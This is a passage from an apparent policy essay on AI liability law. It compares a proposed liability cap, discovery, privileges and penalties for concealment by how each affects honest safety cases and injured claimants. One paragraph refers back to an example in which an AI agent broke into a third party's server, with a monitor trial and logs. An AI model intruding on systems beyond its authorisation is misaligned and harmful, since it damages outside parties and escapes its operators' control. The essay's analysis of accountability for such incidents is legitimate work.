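Kierans and colleagues propose a stronger reward: a cap on liability for developers that a federal body certifies as compliant. To comply, developers would write a safety case for each major model release, covering any unexpected capabilities they discovered during training, and would set up independent safety boards with the power to halt development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would publish templates for recording decisions about risk. They based the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for radiation accidents.

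Kierans and colleagues argue that good records already reduce liability, because American courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. They cite, for example, NIST's advice to have a plan for halting an AI system that poses unacceptable risks. They conclude that many developers appear to be breaching a duty of care already, unless they have plans that the public can't see. That conclusion is too strong, because ignoring a voluntary standard is evidence of negligence but doesn't prove it.

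In some research, judges, lawyers and insurers supported the view that thorough governance records can greatly reduce a nuclear company's liability. But Viscusi's mock jurors punished a company more heavily when it had carefully recorded the price it put on lives, which is a reason for caution.

A liability cap can weaken a developer's incentive to take worthwhile precautions. Suppose an accident could cause $10 billion in damage, the cap is $1 billion, and a precaution costing $20 million would reduce the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $50 million in expected damage but save the developer only $5 million in expected liability. A developer that cared only about money would not take it unless the certifier insisted.

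The certifier would rely heavily on the safety case, but developers have a reason to leave out doubts that might delay certification. Kierans and colleagues set no figure for the cap and do not say whether a developer that hid a danger would lose its protection. Injured people would gain better records, but might recover only a fraction of their losses. The Price-Anderson Act reduces that problem by requiring nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident.

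### Testing a combination

A legislature could combine several of these rules. Claimants would receive the raw facts and the safety case, including the hazard log, under an order protecting trade secrets. Independent investigators' opinions and what witnesses told them could not be used in damages suits. Concealing a danger would carry a penalty, perhaps through an offence like the one in the Automated Vehicles Act for withholding safety information.

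In the hacking example, the owner of the server that the agent broke into would receive the network scan, the record of the engineer's later change, the results of the monitor trial and the logs. An expert could find both failed claims from these without seeing the official report. But the owner would have to pay the expert, so protecting opinions does most harm to people with small claims. If repeating the investigators' analysis cost $200,000, an owner who had lost $50,000 could not sensibly sue alone, although 50 such owners could share the cost at $4,000 each.

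The combination also encourages candour more after an incident than before it. A witness could speak to investigators more freely, but an engineer writing in the hazard log would know that a claimant might read the entry. Only the penalty would discourage the engineer from leaving out a doubt, and an unwritten doubt is hard to detect. If ten people know about a doubt and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it after an incident, it will come out about 40% of the time. The $25 million penalty in the earlier incentive model would then have to rise to about $62 million to have the same effect. If whistleblower protection doubled each person's chance to 10%, the doubt would come out about 65% of the time, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $38 million.

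Investigators are most likely to hear about a doubt that an engineer never wrote down, but staff may stop talking to investigators who pass on what they hear to prosecutors. A separate criminal inquiry would help, as it does in aviation, because prosecutors could question the engineer themselves without using the confidential interview. They might learn less than the investigators did, so some concealment would go unpunished.

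Some evidence supports combining protection with enforcement. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own breaches of environmental law. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity for the breaches they reported. However, these companies had already found the breaches, whereas people writing a safety case are often unsure whether there is a problem.

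If the legislature copied the NTSB statute to protect opinions, the bar would cover only suits for damages. California is seeking penalties and an injunction against OpenAI, so it could still use the investigators' conclusions, and OpenAI's staff would still have a reason to be guarded with the investigators. The protection should also exclude a developer's own report on an incident, or the company could shield damaging facts by presenting them as opinion.

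Most claimants would be better off under the combination than under a privilege for the safety case. Its effect on honest drafting is much less certain and depends mainly on whether the authorities can detect concealment. The table compares the combination with the other rules. Researchers have measured few of these effects, so the entries are judgements based on how each rule works.

| Rule | Effect on honest drafting | Effect on an injured person's ability to prove a claim |
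|---|---|---|
| US discovery | Discourages written doubts | Strong help, once the claim is plausible |
| Trade-secret orders | Slight help, because competitors can't read the document | Little loss to this claimant; later victims may not learn of the fault |
| Sanctions for destroyed evidence | Protect existing records but may discourage new ones | Help if the company lost or destroyed records |
| EU disclosure duty and presumption of a defect | Mild help, because liability does not depend on fault | Strong help for individuals; none for companies |
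| Lawyer-client privilege | Little help; may keep doubts from engineers | Some loss, but the facts remain available |
| Self-critical analysis privilege | Could help greatly if courts applied it reliably | Serious loss of evidence about what the company foresaw |
| Patient-safety privilege | Helps reports made for shared learning | Moderate loss; medical records remain available |
| Exclusion of later improvements | Encourages repairs, but not written reasons for them | Small loss |
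| Aviation's no-blame investigation | Helps witnesses after an accident; no help beforehand | Small loss for those who can afford experts |
| SB 813 as enacted | Little change; may encourage narrow audits | Little change |
| Liability cap proposed by Kierans and colleagues | More documentation, but doubts may threaten certification | Better records, but possibly less compensation |
| Open facts, protected opinions and penalties for concealment | Helps if the authorities can detect concealment | Strong help, but small claims may not justify the cost of experts |
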